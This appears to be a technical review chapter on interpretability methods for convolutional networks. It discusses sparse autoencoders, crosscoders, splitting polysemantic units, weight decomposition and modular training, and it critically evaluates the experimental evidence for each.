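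$$\text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert u_i\rVert$$

There are more features than units, so many combinations of features could rebuild the same *x*. The penalty favours combinations with few active features. It includes the length of $u_i$ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty to almost zero by making the values tiny and the directions long.

The toy model with three features in two units shows why this can work. Its three directions lie 120 degrees apart. One autoencoder might learn exactly those directions, while another might learn four directions along the units' axes, one up and one down for each unit. Both can rebuild each feature perfectly, but their penalties differ (with λ = 1):

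| Feature present | Penalty with the true directions | Penalty with directions along the units |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 |
| Third | 1 | 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 |

The true directions have a lower penalty, so training can find them without labels. But if the first two features always occurred together, the penalty would be 1 with a single direction for the pair and 2 with separate directions, so the autoencoder would merge them. The penalty also makes feature values too small. If a feature's true value is 1, the loss is lowest at 1 − λ/2. Some newer versions, called TopK autoencoders, drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest feature values.

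In a convolutional layer, the autoencoder treats each position in the image as a separate example, and *x* lists every unit's value at that position. The same encoder runs at every position, so each learned feature produces a grid of values, as a unit does. Investigators can therefore test a feature the same way they test a unit, with visualizations, photographs and drawings.

### The missing curve detectors

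Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the network's first five layers. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce little activity, so Gorton sampled ten positions per image and favoured those with strong activity. The last two of these layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. To save computation, Gorton used only one branch of each, including the 5x5 branch of mixed3b, where the curve detectors are concentrated.

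| Layer | Units covered | Features per unit | Features in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a, 3x3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b, 5x5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 |

Some features in mixed3b closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to orientations that fell between the ones those units detect. Gorton confirmed this with the circuits team's test using drawn curves.

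The autoencoders also split mixed units. Unit 44 of conv2d1, which the circuits team could not categorize, separated into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and complex edge patterns. A boundary unit in mixed3b that responded more strongly when there was fur on one side separated into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

Unit 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend partly on λ, which the investigator chooses.

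Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples, but doesn't give the number of new curve detectors or the reconstruction error. The new detectors may also be mixtures of two neighbouring curve units. Such a mixture would respond to angles between those of the two units, whether or not later layers treat those angles as a separate feature. Testing with drawn curves alone can't distinguish a missing detector from a mixture. Ablating the new directions, or tracing how later units use them, would be a better test.

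Gorton later corrected the assumption that each feature stays within one branch, which had justified training on a single branch. An autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b found many features spread over several branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 per cent of its positive weight in the 5x5 branch. The features from the single-branch autoencoders remain valid, but those autoencoders probably missed others.

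### Features that come in rotated families

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct several sets of activations. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) used one to look for the families of rotated features that the circuits team had found by hand. Gorton made 32 versions of each photograph, consisting of 16 rotations and their mirror images. The encoder received mixed3b's activations on the original photograph only, and the decoder had to predict the activations at the corresponding position in all 32 versions.

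Each feature's direction therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version. Rearranging the blocks has the same effect as rotating or reflecting the feature, so the similarity of two features can be defined as their best match over all 32 rearrangements:

$$S_{ij}=\max_{g}\,\cos\big(u_i,\;g(u_j)\big)$$

When Gorton grouped features by this measure, the clusters largely matched the circuits team's families. The blocks also showed each feature's symmetry. A line detector's blocks repeat after 180 degrees, because a line looks the same upside down, while a curve detector's blocks repeat only after a full turn.

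An ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same layer gave less distinct clusters than the crosscoder. However, Gorton compared the ordinary features without first rotating them into alignment, so two curve detectors at different angles could look unrelated. The crosscoder's advantage may therefore come partly from the similarity measure. The crosscoder's description of each feature's symmetry doesn't depend on that comparison, and it could save an investigator a good deal of work with rotated photographs.

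### Splitting one unit at a time

An investigator can study one unit without a dictionary for the whole layer. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) start with the 100 images that most activate the unit. For each image, they average the activation of every unit in the layer over all positions to get a list of numbers, then group images with similar lists. They discard outliers and groups of fewer than five images. The average list of each remaining group is a concept direction.

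In tests on units near the end of Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, the method gave separate directions for apples and sports scenes in a unit that responded to both. It gave only one direction for a unit that responded to elliptical shapes. For a unit that responded to underwater scenes, the result depended on how different two groups had to be to count as separate. The method separated scuba divers from coral and other scenery when the required difference was smaller, and merged them when it was larger.

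Eight people, three of them experts, then judged the images that best matched each direction. In four questions they had to pick out an image that belonged to another direction, and everyone got all four right. In four more they judged a proposed label, and they agreed in 31 of 32 answers. The images clearly had common themes, but the test did not include the original units' images for comparison or check whether the network uses these directions.

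Comparing whole activations has another weakness, because they reflect everything in the image. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, give the example of a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon. The images that excite it also contain aeroplanes or boats, so their whole activations differ even though they excite the unit for the same reason. PURE instead groups images by how the previous layer excited the unit. It scores each unit in that layer by its activity times the gradient, as some of the automatic searches do.

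If a unit responds to both lipstick and wild boar, different earlier units should cause each response, so the lists of scores should form two clusters. Each cluster becomes a "virtual" unit. For a new image, the method computes its list of scores and assigns the image to the nearest cluster.

Dreyer and colleagues applied PURE to the layer before the output in three ResNets. They cropped each image to the part that excited the unit and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were within and between clusters. PURE separated the images better than grouping by activations, and almost as well as grouping the crops with DINOv2. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 units became much more coherent when split in two, which suggests that most units in that layer were not badly mixed. O'Mahony and colleagues found some mixing in most of the units they analysed, but they used a different network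 and a different test.

CLIP is not always reliable for telling whether a unit is mixed. One ResNet-50 unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and the blades of toy windmills. CLIP put the dogs and windmills in separate groups, but PURE did not, because the same earlier units were responsible for both. The same test could help settle the argument about unit 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars. If both excite it through the same inputs, that would support the idea that it detects a shape they share.

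PURE leaves the network unchanged, so its virtual units have no weights of their own to read. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead split the weights themselves. Their example is a ResNet-50 unit that responds to digital clocks and cauliflower. Let *A* be the input from earlier units that matter mainly for clocks, *B* the input from those that matter mainly for cauliflower, and *S* the rest. They build one unit that receives *A* + *S*, one that receives *B* + *S*, and a third that receives *S* alone, then combine them as

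$$(A+S)+(B+S)-S=A+B+S$$

This is exactly what the original unit received, so the network's output doesn't change. Across all the split units, the new unit for the first class had 114 per cent of the original activity on images of that class, while the unit for the second had −9 per cent. On images of the second class, the figures were −21 and 125 per cent. The method needs class labels and handles two meanings at a time, so it is less suitable for early layers, where features such as curves don't correspond to classes.

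*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. Like PURE, it groups a unit's strong responses by the earlier units that caused them, but it chooses the number of groups automatically. It then divides the unit's incoming weights among new subunits. An earlier unit that matters mainly to one group connects only to that group's subunit, and DUNE splits shared weights equally. The subunits add up exactly to the original unit, but this would be true of any division of the weights, even a random one. The evidence for DUNE's division is that random splitting gave much less coherent subunits. So far the method covers only fully connected layers and 1x1 convolutions, so it can't split the 3x3 and 5x5 filters that hold the spatial patterns in a circuit such as the curve detectors.

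### Reconstruction errors and unstable features

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with many kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with eight features per unit, on the last layer of DINOv2. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, so the numbers may not carry over to convolutional networks, but the comparison covers several common objections. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold below which a feature counts as inactive.

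| Method | Variation reproduced | Classification accuracy | Fit of a one-concept description | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 100% | 84.3% | 0.10 | – |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 48% | 77.6% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| JumpReLU | 99.97% | 84.3% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| TopK | 89% | 82.2% | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Archetypal | 85% | 81.3% | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| DUNE | 100% | 84.3% | 0.34 | 0.92 |

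The second and third columns show what is lost when the rebuilt activity replaces the original. The TopK autoencoder lowers accuracy by only about two points but leaves 11 per cent of the variation unexplained. The unexplained variation is more worrying for circuit analysis, because it may contain features that the circuit uses, and the loss recurs at every layer the investigator rewrites. JumpReLU reconstructs the activity accurately, but its features were no easier to describe than the original units.

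The fourth column is the correlation between a feature's activity, across its whole range, and the activity predicted from a single concept. The best methods more than tripled the score of the original units. But a correlation of 0.34 corresponds to only about 12 per cent of the variation, so even the best features have much activity that a short label doesn't explain.

The last column shows whether repeated training on the same data finds the same directions, with 1 meaning identical. Two runs of the standard autoencoder found mostly different directions. If a researcher builds a circuit around a feature that the next run doesn't find, it is hard to say that the feature belongs to the network. Archetypal autoencoders, which Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, address this by requiring each direction to stay close to a weighted average of real activations, which limits the directions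 that training can find. DUNE scored slightly higher, but its test was different because it has no random starting point and its subunits can only be matched within the same original unit.

Principal component analysis, an older method, finds the perpendicular directions along which activity varies most. It is stable, giving the same directions every time, but its score for one-concept descriptions was only 0.14.

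The number of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary often divides a feature into narrower ones, a problem called feature splitting. Curve features could easily split this way, because there is no natural limit to how finely an autoencoder could divide the angles. This makes it difficult to say how many curve detectors InceptionV1 was missing.

High scores may not even mean that an autoencoder has learned much. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues that tested autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. A feature that is easy to describe therefore needs further evidence, such as an intervention on the network, before researchers treat it as part of a circuit.

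### Tracing weights between learned features

Clean features in two layers are only the nodes of a circuit, and the investigator still has to find the weights between them. The usual approach is to combine the network's weights with the directions of the features. If $u_{a,i}$ is the amount of unit *i* in earlier feature *a*, and $v_{b,j}$ is the weight with which the encoder for later feature *b* reads unit *j*, the grid between the features is

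$$V_{ab}(d)=\sum_i\sum_j u_{a,i}\,W_{ij}(d)\,v_{b,j}$$

This has the same fault as multiplying weights through a bottleneck, because it ignores the ReLU on each later unit. With learned features, the problem arises even between neighbouring layers, since the encoder combines the later units only after their ReLUs. The link between two features therefore depends on which other features are active. An investigator can measure the link with gradients, but only for one image at a time.

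The links between features may also be too numerous to read. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that ordinary training makes features sparse but not the connections between them. They train two autoencoders together, one on a layer's input and one on its output, and add a penalty on the gradients between their features. Training the pair took about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder. There were far fewer strong links, and the features remained about as easy to interpret. The links were sparser in a trained network than in one with random weights, so the sparsity partly reflects what the network learned. However, the experiments covered only MLP layers in language models, and in a convolutional network every pair of features would have a grid of links.

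A transcoder avoids the original ReLUs by replacing a layer's computation with a wider one whose hidden features are sparse. Bağcı and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy on DINOv2 from 84.3 to 79.7 per cent. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) studies bilinear layers, which multiply two weighted sums instead of applying a ReLU. The interactions between features then follow directly from the weights, but the method requires a network built with such layers.

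*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* gives the most developed example of a circuit between learned features in a convolutional network. It trained TopK autoencoders on the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e, with 16 features per unit and 32 active at a time. One circuit begins in mixed4b with features for animals facing left and animals facing right. Both feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds features in mixed4d for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs. The first step resembles the older dog-head circuit, which has separate left and right pathways.

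This is encouraging, but the example covers only three layers, and the paper doesn't measure how well the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour or how much other features contribute. The paper also mentions a circuit that Gorton found between mixed5a and mixed5b. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied features in the final stage of another convolutional network, an aircraft classifier, but not the path leading to them. Kowal and colleagues' concept diagrams can cover every layer, but the links record how often one concept supports another, not the weights that connect them.

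Nobody appears to have published a complete circuit of learned features in a convolutional network, traced from the pixels to the output and tested by running it without the rest of the network. The curve circuit, which was read by hand, has still been tested more thoroughly than circuits of learned features, although its nodes are ordinary units.

### Decomposing the weights instead

The difficulty with weights arises because autoencoders begin with activations and leave the computation for later. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start from the weights. They treat all the weights of a network as one long list $\theta$ and look for components $P_c$ of the same length that add up to it:

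$$\theta=\sum_c P_c$$

The method optimizes for components that are individually simple, with only a few needed for any one input. A component can span units and layers, so one component could contain all the weights that detect a curve. On three toy models with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms, including features in superposition, with small errors.

To reduce computation, later versions build each weight matrix from simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. They also use a stricter test of which pieces are needed for a given input. If two pieces contribute +5 and −5 to the output, removing either one changes the output by 5, but removing both changes nothing. A test that only removes both would miss their effects. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore removes random combinations of the pieces judged unnecessary, by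 different amounts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The components were about as interpretable as transcoder features and showed less feature splitting. The team also used them to rewrite by hand the part of the model that predicts emotions, which directly tested whether they had understood the weights. Decomposition still takes a lot of computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces this by decomposing only what the network uses for chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component. Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages,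 using about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition.

These experiments used toy models and language models, and there seems to be no published attempt on a convolutional network. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the approach suits any architecture, and it is easy to see what a piece of a convolutional layer might look like:

$$W_{ij}(d)\approx\sum_c r_{c,i}(d)\,w_{c,j}$$

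Each piece would detect one spatial pattern $r_c$ across the earlier units and add a fixed mixture $w_c$ of later units wherever the pattern occurs. The circuits team's factorization of the high-low frequency detectors was an early version of a similar idea, but it grouped weights only by their values and did not check which ones the network needed for a given image. A convolutional version would also have to account for a piece being needed at some positions and not others, since a photograph may contain a curve in one corner and blank sky everywhere else.

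## Training a network in modules

Sparse autoencoders and weight decomposition are methods for untangling a network after it has been trained. Researchers have also tried to train networks that are less tangled from the start. If a network divided its work among modules, which are groups of units connected only weakly to other groups, researchers could study one module at a time.

A fully connected layer that links 64 units to 64 others has 4,096 weights. If the units on each side are split into four groups of 16 and each group connects only to its match, 1,024 weights remain, and a circuit inside one module can involve at most 256 of them. Ablating part of one module also does not affect the other three, at least until a later layer combines their outputs.

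Training a network in modules helps only if the computation of interest lies inside one module. Four modules could be completely separate and still each do a quarter of the computation for every photograph, and every circuit would then span all four. To be useful, modules therefore have to be specialized as well as separate.

### Modules in ordinary networks

Ordinary training might already produce modules. To find out, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a convolutional network as a graph. Each channel is a node, and the strength of the link between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the grid of weights between them. They then used spectral clustering, an algorithm that tries to divide a graph where its links are weakest, to sort the units into 12 clusters $X_1,\dots,X_{12}$. Their score for the division is

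$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{12}\frac{\text{weight of the links that leave } X_i}{\text{weight of all links at the units of } X_i}$$

Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's weight that connects it to other clusters. That share was about 86 per cent in untrained fully connected networks.

Any uneven set of weights will form clusters to some degree, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the shuffled networks for comparison. They tested six ImageNet classifiers, including three ResNets and Inception V3, and found them more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. A version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 was usually no more clusterable than its shuffled copies, unless training included both pruning and dropout, which randomly switches units off. Training therefore often creates some modular structure, but a network can be more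 clusterable than its shuffled copies and still have most of its weight between clusters.

Finding clusters in a network's weights doesn't show that they have different functions. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compared clusters with random groups of the same size from the same layer. In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, removing a cluster found from the weights lowered accuracy about 1.5 times as much as removing a random group. In ResNet-18, an unusually large number of clusters were important, but the average cluster mattered slightly less than a random group.

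They also optimized images to excite all the units in a cluster together. In VGG-16, such an image excited a cluster somewhat more strongly than it could excite a random group, which suggests that the units in a cluster respond to related things. But the clusters did not specialize in particular classes. Removing one usually harmed the classes more evenly than removing a random group did. This makes sense in a convolutional network, where many classes share the same curves and textures. A test based on class labels could therefore miss a good module of curve detectors.

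Some architectures have divisions built in. AlexNet's designers split its first two layers into two branches so that they could train it on two graphics processors. The branches exchange no information until after the second layer. One branch learned black-and-white edge filters and the other learned colour detectors. Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found the same specialization when they retrained AlexNet, when they gave other architectures two branches, and when they trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

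Most layers of InceptionV1 have parallel branches, and some of these branches are specialized. The 5x5 branch of mixed3b has 96 of the layer's 480 units but contains all 30 units that respond to curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes. If units were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be about $(1/5)^{30}$, or less than one in $10^{20}$. In the previous layer, the 5x5 branch has 32 of 256 units and contains all nine that distinguish colour from black and white. The large filters may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it, because the 5x5 branch specializes in colour in one layer and in curves in the next.

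*Branch Specialization* attributes this division to a feedback loop during training. The first half of a branch benefits from forming features that the second half can use, and the second half benefits from using the features the first half supplies. The division may also exist without branches. The first two layers of InceptionV1 have none, but a factorization of the absolute weights between them showed that the main difference in how units connect is between colour and black and white. The second largest difference seemed to be between fine and coarse detail. This suggested that a network with four branches would also divide by level of detail, and a small network built to test the idea did.

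This suggests that some computations already belong together, which is encouraging for modular training. However, the branches of InceptionV1 separate broad types of feature, not whole circuits. They rejoin at the end of every layer, so each branch of the next layer can take input from all of them.

### Rewarding weights inside modules

Filan and colleagues tried two ways to strengthen the clusters. The first adds a training penalty that is smaller when the network's graph is easier to divide. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, adding this penalty to pruning reduced the share of weight leaving a cluster from 59 to 46 per cent, but also reduced test accuracy from 93.4 to 89.6 per cent. The second gives each unit a random tag before training and weakens the starting weights between units with different tags. This worked well in fully connected networks without lowering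 accuracy, but had much less effect in convolutional ones, and Filan and colleagues concede that they failed to make convolutional networks more clusterable.

Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, gives every unit a position in space and penalizes long connections more than short ones. Units that work together then tend to end up near each other.

The simplest method fixes the modules in advance and rewards the network for keeping its weights inside them. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, define the *clusterability* of a layer as the share of its squared weights that lies inside modules:

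$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\;\mathbb{1}[i\text{ and }j\text{ are in the same module}]}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If no weights connect different modules, *C* is 1. If all weights are equally large and the *k* modules are of equal size, *C* is 1/*k*.

An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 had a clusterability of only 0.6 when a version of spectral clustering divided it into two clusters, against 0.5 expected by chance. The algorithm may have missed a better division, because it doesn't always find a good one and trying every division is infeasible. In the language model Pythia-70m, for example, the four clusters it found scored 0.240, slightly worse than the 0.25 expected by chance.

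They then trained networks with clusterability as part of the goal:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\lambda\sum_{\text{layers}}C$$

The sum covers the layers that Golechha and colleagues chose to make modular, and λ sets the weight given to modularity. Units have no fixed roles before training, so they used consecutive blocks of units, all the same size, as the modules. They also tried starting from clusters found by the algorithm, but the advantage of doing so disappeared during training.

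The method succeeds in making networks modular. After two rounds of further training, Pythia-70m had a clusterability of 0.966 with four modules. A small transformer that learned to add numbers reached almost complete clusterability and still solved its task.

Modules can still affect each other considerably when clusterability is high, because the measure squares the weights and so counts small ones very little. For example, a unit in a layer with four modules of 16 might have a weight of 1 on every input from its own module and 0.13 on every input from the other three. Its inputs have a clusterability of about 0.95. But if every input has an activity of 1, the 16 inputs from its own module contribute 16 and the 48 from other modules contribute 6.2, which is more than a quarter of the total.

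### Smaller circuits, but not specialized modules

Golechha and colleagues tested whether modular networks have smaller circuits by pruning each network separately for every class. As in ACDC, they removed connections that didn't contribute. The *effective circuit size* for a class is the fraction of parameters left. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had an average of 61.25 per cent more parameters than the modular network's, with a range of 33 to 90 per cent across classes. For handwritten digits, the average difference was about 38 per cent, with a range of 8 to 68 per cent.

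Modular training made the CIFAR-10 circuits a little under 40 per cent smaller, though they were already small, at about 1 per cent of the network or less. The network is also tiny, with one convolutional layer of 16 filters, two hidden layers of 64 units and about 267,000 weights, almost all of them between the convolutional layer and the first hidden layer. All its filters act directly on the image's colours, so it has no grids of weights between learned features, such as those that make up the curve circuit in InceptionV1.

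It is also unclear how much of the reduction in circuit size comes from the modules. The extra term in the loss pushes the weights between modules towards zero, and pruning can then remove them with almost no effect on performance. A penalty that shrinks weights without regard to modules might make circuits just as small. Comparing the two kinds of training would settle this, but Golechha and colleagues compared the modular network only with an ordinary one.

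Golechha and colleagues report that the modular network classified every CIFAR-10 category with an accuracy above 95 per cent. This figure probably refers to photographs used in training, because the much deeper VGG that Filan and colleagues trained reached 86 to 91 per cent on test photographs. If the pruning also used the training photographs, the circuits may include connections that help the network memorize them.

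In early versions of the paper, from 2025, Golechha and colleagues also claimed that the modules specialized. They ran the network with only one module switched on, then with only one switched off. One module seemed both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, and another for deer. The module for ships also helped with airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front.

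However, removing any quarter of a layer is likely to harm some classes more than others, so the result needs to be compared with the same test on an ordinary network. When Golechha and colleagues made that comparison, the modules were not reliably more specialized than groups of units in a non-modular network. They withdrew the claim in the third version of the paper, in July 2025, which is now called *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) had earlier claimed that modular training gave CIFAR-10 classes smaller, disjoint circuits. Golechha withdrew it on 26 July 2025.

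A test on GPT-2 Small shows that modules can be separate without being specialized. Golechha and colleagues took examples that the model got right and tested each of four modules by switching off the other three. No single module was enough for about 30 per cent of the examples in the ordinary model, compared with about 1 per cent in the modular model. But for many examples, any one of three modules was enough. Modules that can replace one another have not divided the work between them. The rest of the model stayed on, however, and may have done much of that work.

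*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) studied the same problem in controlled experiments. According to the summary in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026), a modular structure was not enough to produce specialization, which may also depend on the architecture and on how limited the modules' resources are. Resource limits plausibly matter because a module with enough capacity for every task is under little pressure to specialize.

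### Do modules limit superposition?

Golechha and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect cleaner features. Since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units, they argue that four modules of 16 units have far less room for superposition than one layer of 64:

$$4e^{16}\ll e^{64}$$

They base this on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For a number ε between 0 and 1, the lemma guarantees that *m* points in a space of any size can be moved into *n* dimensions without changing the distances between them by more than about a fraction ε, as long as

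$$n>\frac{8\ln m}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad m<e^{\varepsilon^2 n/8}$$

The lemma gives a lower bound on the number of points that will fit, so it can't set a maximum on the number of features in a module. With ε = 0.5 and *n* = 64, it guarantees room for $e^2$, or about seven points, although a 64-dimensional space holds 64 exactly perpendicular directions. For a module of 16 units, it guarantees room for only one point.

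A smaller space holds fewer nearly perpendicular directions, so the argument's conclusion may be right even though the lemma doesn't prove it. But taken at face value, $e^{16}$ still allows a module of 16 units to represent almost nine million features. The toy model of superposition stored three features in only two units. Two such pairs with no connections between them would have a clusterability of exactly 1, but all four units would still have mixed meanings.

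The module boundaries restrict only the weights between two layers. A feature can still be a combination of units from several modules, and the next layer can use that combination if its weights are not divided in the same way.

Modules might even increase the pressure for features to share units. If two modules both use the same edge feature, each must represent it separately, which leaves fewer units for other features. Whether this matters in practice depends on how many features the modules have in common.

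Golechha and colleagues' second argument relies on the fact that a ReLU network computes a different linear function for each pattern of units switched on and off. They conclude that a modular network has far fewer patterns because they add the modules' pattern counts instead of multiplying them. Two modules with two units each have four patterns apiece and 16 together, as many as four units in a single group. A modular layer may still compute a simpler function because it has fewer weights.

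Modules could help in a more modest way, by reducing the number of unrelated meanings an investigator has to consider for each unit. If only features of vehicles reached a module, its units could not respond to cats, though some might still respond to both wheels and windows. The modules would have to be specialized as well as separate, and training for clusterability did not reliably produce such modules.

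### Making modules compete for images

Rossigneux and Haroun tried to get specialization directly. Their method, Sparse Competitive Modules, leaves the weights unrestricted and allows only one module in a layer to be active for each image. The network first computes the whole layer as usual. If $h(x)$ is the layer's activity on image *x*, and $h_k(x)$ is the part in module *k*, the energy of the module is

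$$E_k(x)=\lVert h_k(x)\rVert=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i\in k}h_i(x)^2}$$

Within a layer, the network keeps the module with the highest energy on and sets the others to zero, so the classification error trains only that module.

This rule could easily fail. A module that starts with slightly stronger responses wins more images, so it gets more training and wins still more, until it handles everything. Rossigneux and Haroun prevent this with two terms in the loss, both based on entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. They first turn the energies into probabilities:

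$$q_k(x)=\frac{e^{E_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{k'}e^{E_{k'}(x)/\tau}}$$

Here τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the strongest module. If *H* is the entropy and $\bar q$ is the average of *q* over a batch of images, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}+\alpha\big[\text{average of }H(q(x))-H(\bar q)\big]$$

The first term in brackets is low when each image is clearly matched to one module. The second is high when the batch as a whole uses all the modules equally. The following cases for four modules show why both terms are necessary.

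| How a batch is routed | Average entropy per image | Entropy of average use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image has equal probabilities for all four modules | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Every image goes to module 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each image clearly prefers one module, and each module gets a quarter of the images | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

Only the last case lowers the loss. The extra terms do not use class labels, so they do not require dogs to share a module. The method differs from gradient routing, in which people decide in advance which data may change which part of the network.

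Rossigneux and Haroun later refined the method by also making the modules compete for units. They placed the units on a ring and let each module learn how much of the ring to occupy, within a fixed total. This made the modules more specialized but blurred the boundaries between them, because a unit could belong partly to one module and partly to its neighbour.

They tested the method on networks with three convolutional layers, followed by three fully connected hidden layers of 512 units each, called fc1, fc2 and fc3. The main experiments used 100 ImageNet classes and four modules in fc2. To measure specialization, they computed the *mutual information* between an image's class and its module, which is 0 if knowing the class gives no clue to the module. With four equally used modules, it reaches its maximum of 1.39 when all images of a class go to the same module.

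| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 |
| ImageNet-100, clusterability loss | 57.67% | 0.049 |
| ImageNet-100, competing modules | 57.84% | 0.649 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 47.76% | 0.114 |
| CIFAR-100, clusterability loss | 49.00% | 0.139 |
| CIFAR-100, competing modules | 48.94% | 0.493 |

For the first two kinds of training, which have no routing, the "module" of an image is the block of units with the highest energy. On ImageNet-100, competition raised the mutual information eighteenfold and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Two random choices of 100 classes gave similar results.

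The modules also reflect similarities between classes. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. When Rossigneux and Haroun trained new networks with 8 or 16 modules, the groups of classes sharing a module became finer, and many were subdivisions of the earlier ones. About 28 per cent of the pairs of classes that shared a module in a four-module network also shared one in an eight-module network, compared with 14 per cent for random assignments.

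For circuit analysis, the main attraction is that most of the layer is off on any given image. To learn how the network recognized one dog, an investigator can largely ignore three of the four modules. Each module also has to work without the others. When Rossigneux and Haroun kept all the modules on during training and used only one for the test, accuracy fell, even though the energies still reflected the classes. Turning on all the modules in a network trained with one at a time also lowered accuracy, from 58.06 to 53.54 per cent.

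However, mutual information favors the modular network in this comparison. The two entropy terms train it to make the choice of module depend strongly on the image, while nothing trains an ordinary network to concentrate its activity in one arbitrary block. The large difference therefore shows mainly that the routing follows classes, not how much each module matters for recognizing them.

### What happens when a module is removed

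Rossigneux and Haroun tested this by ablation, in a network with four competing modules in both fc2 and fc3. They assigned each class to the module it used most, removed one module at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy on that module's classes with the loss on all the others. The table gives these losses in percentage points.

| Layer and training | Own classes | Other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
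| fc2, competing modules | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| fc2, ordinary | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| fc2, clusterability loss | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| fc3, competing modules | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |
| fc3, ordinary | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |
| fc3, clusterability loss | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |

In fc2, the gap for competing modules is almost the same as for arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network, and the eighteenfold advantage in mutual information has nearly disappeared. Most of the experiments use fc2, so this is a serious weakness in the evidence that its modules do different work. In fc3 the advantage is clear, with a gap almost three times as large as in the ordinary network.

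Mutual information also failed to predict which layer would show the larger gap. In a run with the same settings, it was 0.615 in fc2 and 0.307 in fc3. If high mutual information meant that the network relied on a module to recognize its classes, fc2 should have had the larger gap.

The result looks somewhat better as a ratio than as a difference. Removing a competing module from fc2 harmed its own classes about twice as much as the others, compared with 1.5 times as much in the ordinary network. The choice of measure matters here, and there is no obvious reason to prefer the difference. Each row comes from a single training run, so a gap of 0.4 points between two runs means very little either way.

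Classes did not depend entirely on their own modules. Without that module, accuracy on its classes fell by an average of 22 points in fc2, compared with the full network's overall accuracy of about 59 per cent. Some images of a class go to other modules, and perhaps another module can partly take over when the preferred one is missing. In either case, studying only the main module for a class would miss part of how the network recognizes it.

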